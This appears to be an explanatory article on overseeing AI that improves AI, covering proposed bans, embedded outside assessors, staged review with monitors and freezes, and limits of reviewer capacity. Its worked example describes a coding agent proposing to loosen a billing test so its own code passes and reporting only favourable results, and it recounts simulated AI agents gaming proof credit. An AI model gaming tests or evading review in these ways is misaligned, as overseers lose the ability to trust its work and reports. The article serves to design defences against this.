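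Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026) reports that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill has not become law. In November, Casar named a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI as a priority for the next Congress.

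The narrower ban would need a careful definition. A ban on all AI work that improves a later model would prohibit the AlphaEvolve work that cut Gemini's training time by 1%, and probably the Claude reviewer that catches bugs in Anthropic's code. If the ban covered only systems that design their successors with no human involvement, it would prohibit something no company says it has, and an agent could still rewrite the tests its code must pass. A law could instead forbid companies to let any AI system approve changes to its own tests, monitors or permissions. That rule would apply to current practice, and auditors could use access records to check compliance.

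### Assessors inside the companies

Two companies have begun letting outsiders observe this work closely. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes agreements OpenAI made in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

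Anthropic likens the METR staff to bank examiners who work inside a bank. The comparison is fair about where they work, but a bank examiner's regulator can demand records and order changes, whereas METR's access depends on Anthropic's continued consent. Salvaggio notes METR's close ties to the industry and says Anthropic commissioned the assessment METR published in November, although METR took no payment for it and publicly criticised the company's redactions.

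Six people couldn't read every change Anthropic's agents make, and trying to would be a poor use of their time. They could instead test the review process, for example by picking approved changes at random, asking each approver what the evidence was, and repeating the checks. They could also ask for the log of refused changes. If it shows no refusals in a year, either the proposals were unusually good or nobody was really reviewing them.

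### A ban, staged review or resilience

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* describes broad agreement that self-improving systems need a new kind of oversight, but no consensus on what it should look like. The main proposals are based on different assumptions about what reviewers will be able to do.

The argument for a ban is that reviewers may be unable to tell a safe change from an unsafe one, which every form of review requires. Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, quotes the AISI letter's warning that "there is no reliable evidence" that current techniques can ensure the safety of more capable systems. If that is right, a review board would be approving changes it can't evaluate, and each approved change would influence the next model. A ban would at least keep mistakes from compounding while researchers look for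 better methods. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), issued with two other organisations during the UN General Assembly, urged governments to limit recursive self-improvement. Days later Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies*, called on behalf of the Future of Life Institute for immediate limits on its use.

Enforcement is the main difficulty. Anthropic says it would probably slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but that verification is hard because a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, computing hardware has many legitimate uses, and whoever secretly continues could take the lead. A pause by one company would mostly change which company was in front. Any agreement would also have to settle what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides. A ban on self-improvement would be even harder to verify than a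 ban on large training runs, because an agent can rewrite a scaffold on ordinary computers.

Ginns, Preston and Murray (2026), in *How to govern self-improving AI*, expect no such agreement soon and propose staged review instead. In their design, an AI research model works in a sandbox and can act only through a gateway, a piece of ordinary software that records every action and can stop any of them. The review then works as follows:

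1. Before a project starts, human researchers sort the expected actions into risk tiers.
2. Routine actions go ahead at full speed. Anything harder to reverse, such as a change to the next model's training or to the evaluations that will judge it, needs a written case and a person's approval.
3. A monitor from the same provider checks every action before it happens.
4. A monitor from another provider must also approve everything that isn't routine, and it checks samples of the rest. It reports to an external panel instead of the developer.
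5. Any monitor can freeze the work, but only a person on the external panel can lift the freeze.

This is an unusually strict separation of duties because nobody inside the company can restart a frozen run. It also covers changes to evaluations whether or not a new model is involved. But nobody has tried the design in a working laboratory. Ginns and colleagues tested it on paper against five hypothetical incidents and found that it would have stopped three before they took effect. It would also require companies to let a competitor's model view their most secret work, which they are unlikely to do unless the law requires it. The design also relies heavily on monitoring, but AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) on monitorability warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could become less effective as AI develops.

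Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan put more weight on what happens outside the laboratory. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they accept that AI is transformative and that its capabilities will keep improving quickly, but argue that human and organisational change will determine how quickly AI affects society. They call for institutional reform and consider societal resilience the most neglected defence. The best argument for this approach is that it doesn't require anyone to catch every bad change. A hospital that tests software before using it, or a utility that can run without its network, has some protection against a faulty model, whether the fault came from an agent, a careless engineer or an attacker.

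But outside institutions can respond only to problems they learn about. Weakening a monitor inside a laboratory may have no visible effect until a successor model with the resulting faults reaches millions of users at once. Resilience also takes years to build, and GovAI thinks automated research might compress years of AI progress into months. Kapoor and colleagues take automated AI research seriously but don't assume that it ends in superintelligence, so the disagreement is partly about how much time institutions will have.

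Resilience would be worthwhile under any of these forecasts, and a ban might become practical if verification improves. But of these proposals, only some form of staged review gives maintainers a way to handle an agent's request to change a test now.

### One proposal, reviewed from start to finish

Suppose the coding agent from the billing company has fixed the rounding bug. The company's test suite generates 400 invoices and fails any whose total is more than one cent off the expected total. The agent's new code fails on three of them. The agent reports that the expected totals are out of date and proposes raising the tolerance to ten cents, which would let its code pass. The figures in this example are invented.

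The agent may propose a change to the tests, but it has read-only access to the folder that holds them. The company also requires it to submit the test change separately from the code change. If the two arrived together, a reviewer would see only that everything passes.

The merge system, not the agent, then runs both versions of the code against both versions of the tests:

| | Original tests (one cent) | Proposed tests (ten cents) |
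|---|---|---|
| **Old billing code** | 10 failures | 0 failures |
| **Agent's new code** | 3 failures | 0 failures |

The top right-hand cell shows that the old code also passes the proposed tests, so those tests can't detect the bug the agent had to fix. The agent would naturally report only the bottom row, which doesn't reveal this.

The company also keeps 40 copies of the billing program in which engineers have planted known faults. The original tests catch 37 of them and the proposed tests catch 21. This check is useful for less obvious proposals, because a change to the tests can leave current results the same and still stop the tests from catching later bugs.

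A maintainer responsible for the billing tests decides whether to approve the test change. The engineer who assigned the repair shouldn't approve it alone, since she wants the job finished. The maintainer refuses the ten-cent tolerance. Because the agent claimed that the expected figures were wrong, an accountant works out the three disputed invoices by hand. Two of the expected totals do use an old tax rate, but on the third invoice the agent's code is wrong.

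The agent then submits a narrower change that keeps the one-cent tolerance and replaces the two outdated totals with the accountant's figures. The old code fails the revised tests eight times and the new code fails once. The tests still catch 37 of the 40 planted faults. The maintainer approves the change, and a separate service account installs the new tests. The agent fixes its remaining error and submits the code only after the tests are installed, so the code has to pass tests that someone else has approved. As a last check, the accounting team runs the code on 200 invoices the agent has never seen.

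In the meantime, the original tests stay in force and the agent's code stays out of the main program. The company also has to decide what to do about the old billing code, which is still running and gets eight invoices in 400 (2%) wrong. The permission experiments showed that keeping the existing version is a poor fallback when it is known to be faulty. The company could hold back invoices of the affected kind and have a person check them until the repair is ready.

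The merge system writes the log and stores it where the agent can't edit it. For each proposal, the log contains:

- the exact versions of the tests, the code, the model and the scaffold;
- the agent's stated reason for the change;
- the results of all four runs and the planted-fault check;
- who approved or refused the change, when, and why;
- which earlier test results are out of date because the tests have changed.

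The log should record refusals as well as approvals. An agent can reword a refused change and resubmit it, perhaps to a different reviewer. If each reviewer approves a bad proposal one time in ten, and their mistakes are independent, the proposal has a 65% chance of being approved at least once in ten attempts. A reviewer who can see nine earlier refusals will examine the tenth request much more carefully.

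This review took an accountant, a maintainer and perhaps two hours. It was easier than many reviews because invoices have right answers and the tests run the same way every time. If the agent had proposed a new prompt for a model that judges whether customer letters are polite, the company could still have run the old and new prompts on the same letters, but someone would have had to read the letters on which the results differed and decide which result was right.

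### When there are more changes than readers

A two-hour review is practical for one test change but not for thousands. ai-monitor reports that around 30,000 agents work at the same time on Anthropic's internal platform. If each proposed one change to a control procedure every 30 days, people would have about 1,000 proposals to review each day, which would take about 250 full-time reviewers at two hours per proposal. Similarly, a researcher who directs six eight-hour days' worth of agent work each day, and spends an hour checking each of the six, has only two hours of an eight-hour workday left for everything else.

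Anthropic says that human code review has already become a bottleneck, and explains this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the slowest remaining step limits the speed of the whole. Suppose a change used to take nine hours to write and one hour to review. If an agent writes it instantly, the work takes one hour instead of ten, and a better agent can't make it any faster. Only a shorter review can, so as agents improve, there is steadily more pressure to shorten the review that protects the company.

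A shortage of reviewers can weaken review without looking like a failure. If agents submit 120 proposals a day and reviewers can handle 100, the queue grows by 20 a day and reaches 600 after 30 working days, when a new proposal waits six days. Managers may then tell reviewers to hurry, or let a change take effect if nobody objects within a day. The written rule that a person must review each change could stay in place after both decisions, but it would no longer mean much. A safer rule is that an unread change never takes effect. The shortage then shows up as delay, which gives the company a reason to limit how many changes its agents submit.

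Sorting changes by risk reduces reviewers' workload. If agents make 10,000 changes a day and 2% affect control procedures, reviewers can concentrate on those 200. But whatever sorts the changes is itself a control procedure. If a model does the sorting and wrongly labels 5% of the 200 as routine, ten changes a day will skip human review. A fixed rule that sends every edit in the tests and monitors folders to a person is harder to get around, although it would miss an edit to a shared library that a monitor depends on. A company probably needs both, with people checking a random sample of the changes the model labels routine.

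Sampling gives limited protection. Suppose 4,000 routine changes include 20 harmful ones, and people examine a random 5%. They have about a 64% chance of finding at least one harmful change, which is enough to show that the sorting has a problem, but the others will already be running. Sampling therefore suits changes that a company can easily undo and is a poor way to review a monitor or the grades for a successor's training data.

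Review can come too late even when there are few changes to review. Frontier's *AI Is Starting to Build Its Successor. Who Gets to Say Wait?* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind simulation of a mathematics conference with 100 AI agents. One agent found a way to get credit for proofs that proved nothing, and others copied it. Some agents reported the cheating, and one sent the organisers a technical report with a fix. The contest collapsed about half an hour after the trick was discovered, and people read the complaints only afterwards. The monitoring produced accurate warnings, but no rule stopped the contest until someone had read them.

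An automatic freeze would have provided that time, but it would also have stopped some harmless work. A freeze makes most sense where a mistake would be hard to undo, so a company might let agents keep working despite a complaint about a billing test but freeze any run in which an agent has changed its own monitor.

Companies could also measure how often their reviewers catch harmful changes. Airports do this with screeners by projecting images of fictitious weapons into X-ray scans. An AI company could plant one harmful test change among every hundred genuine proposals, block it from taking effect, and record how often reviewers refused it. If the catch rate fell from 90% to 60% as the queue grew, the company would know that its approvals had become much less reliable, which signed forms alone would not show.
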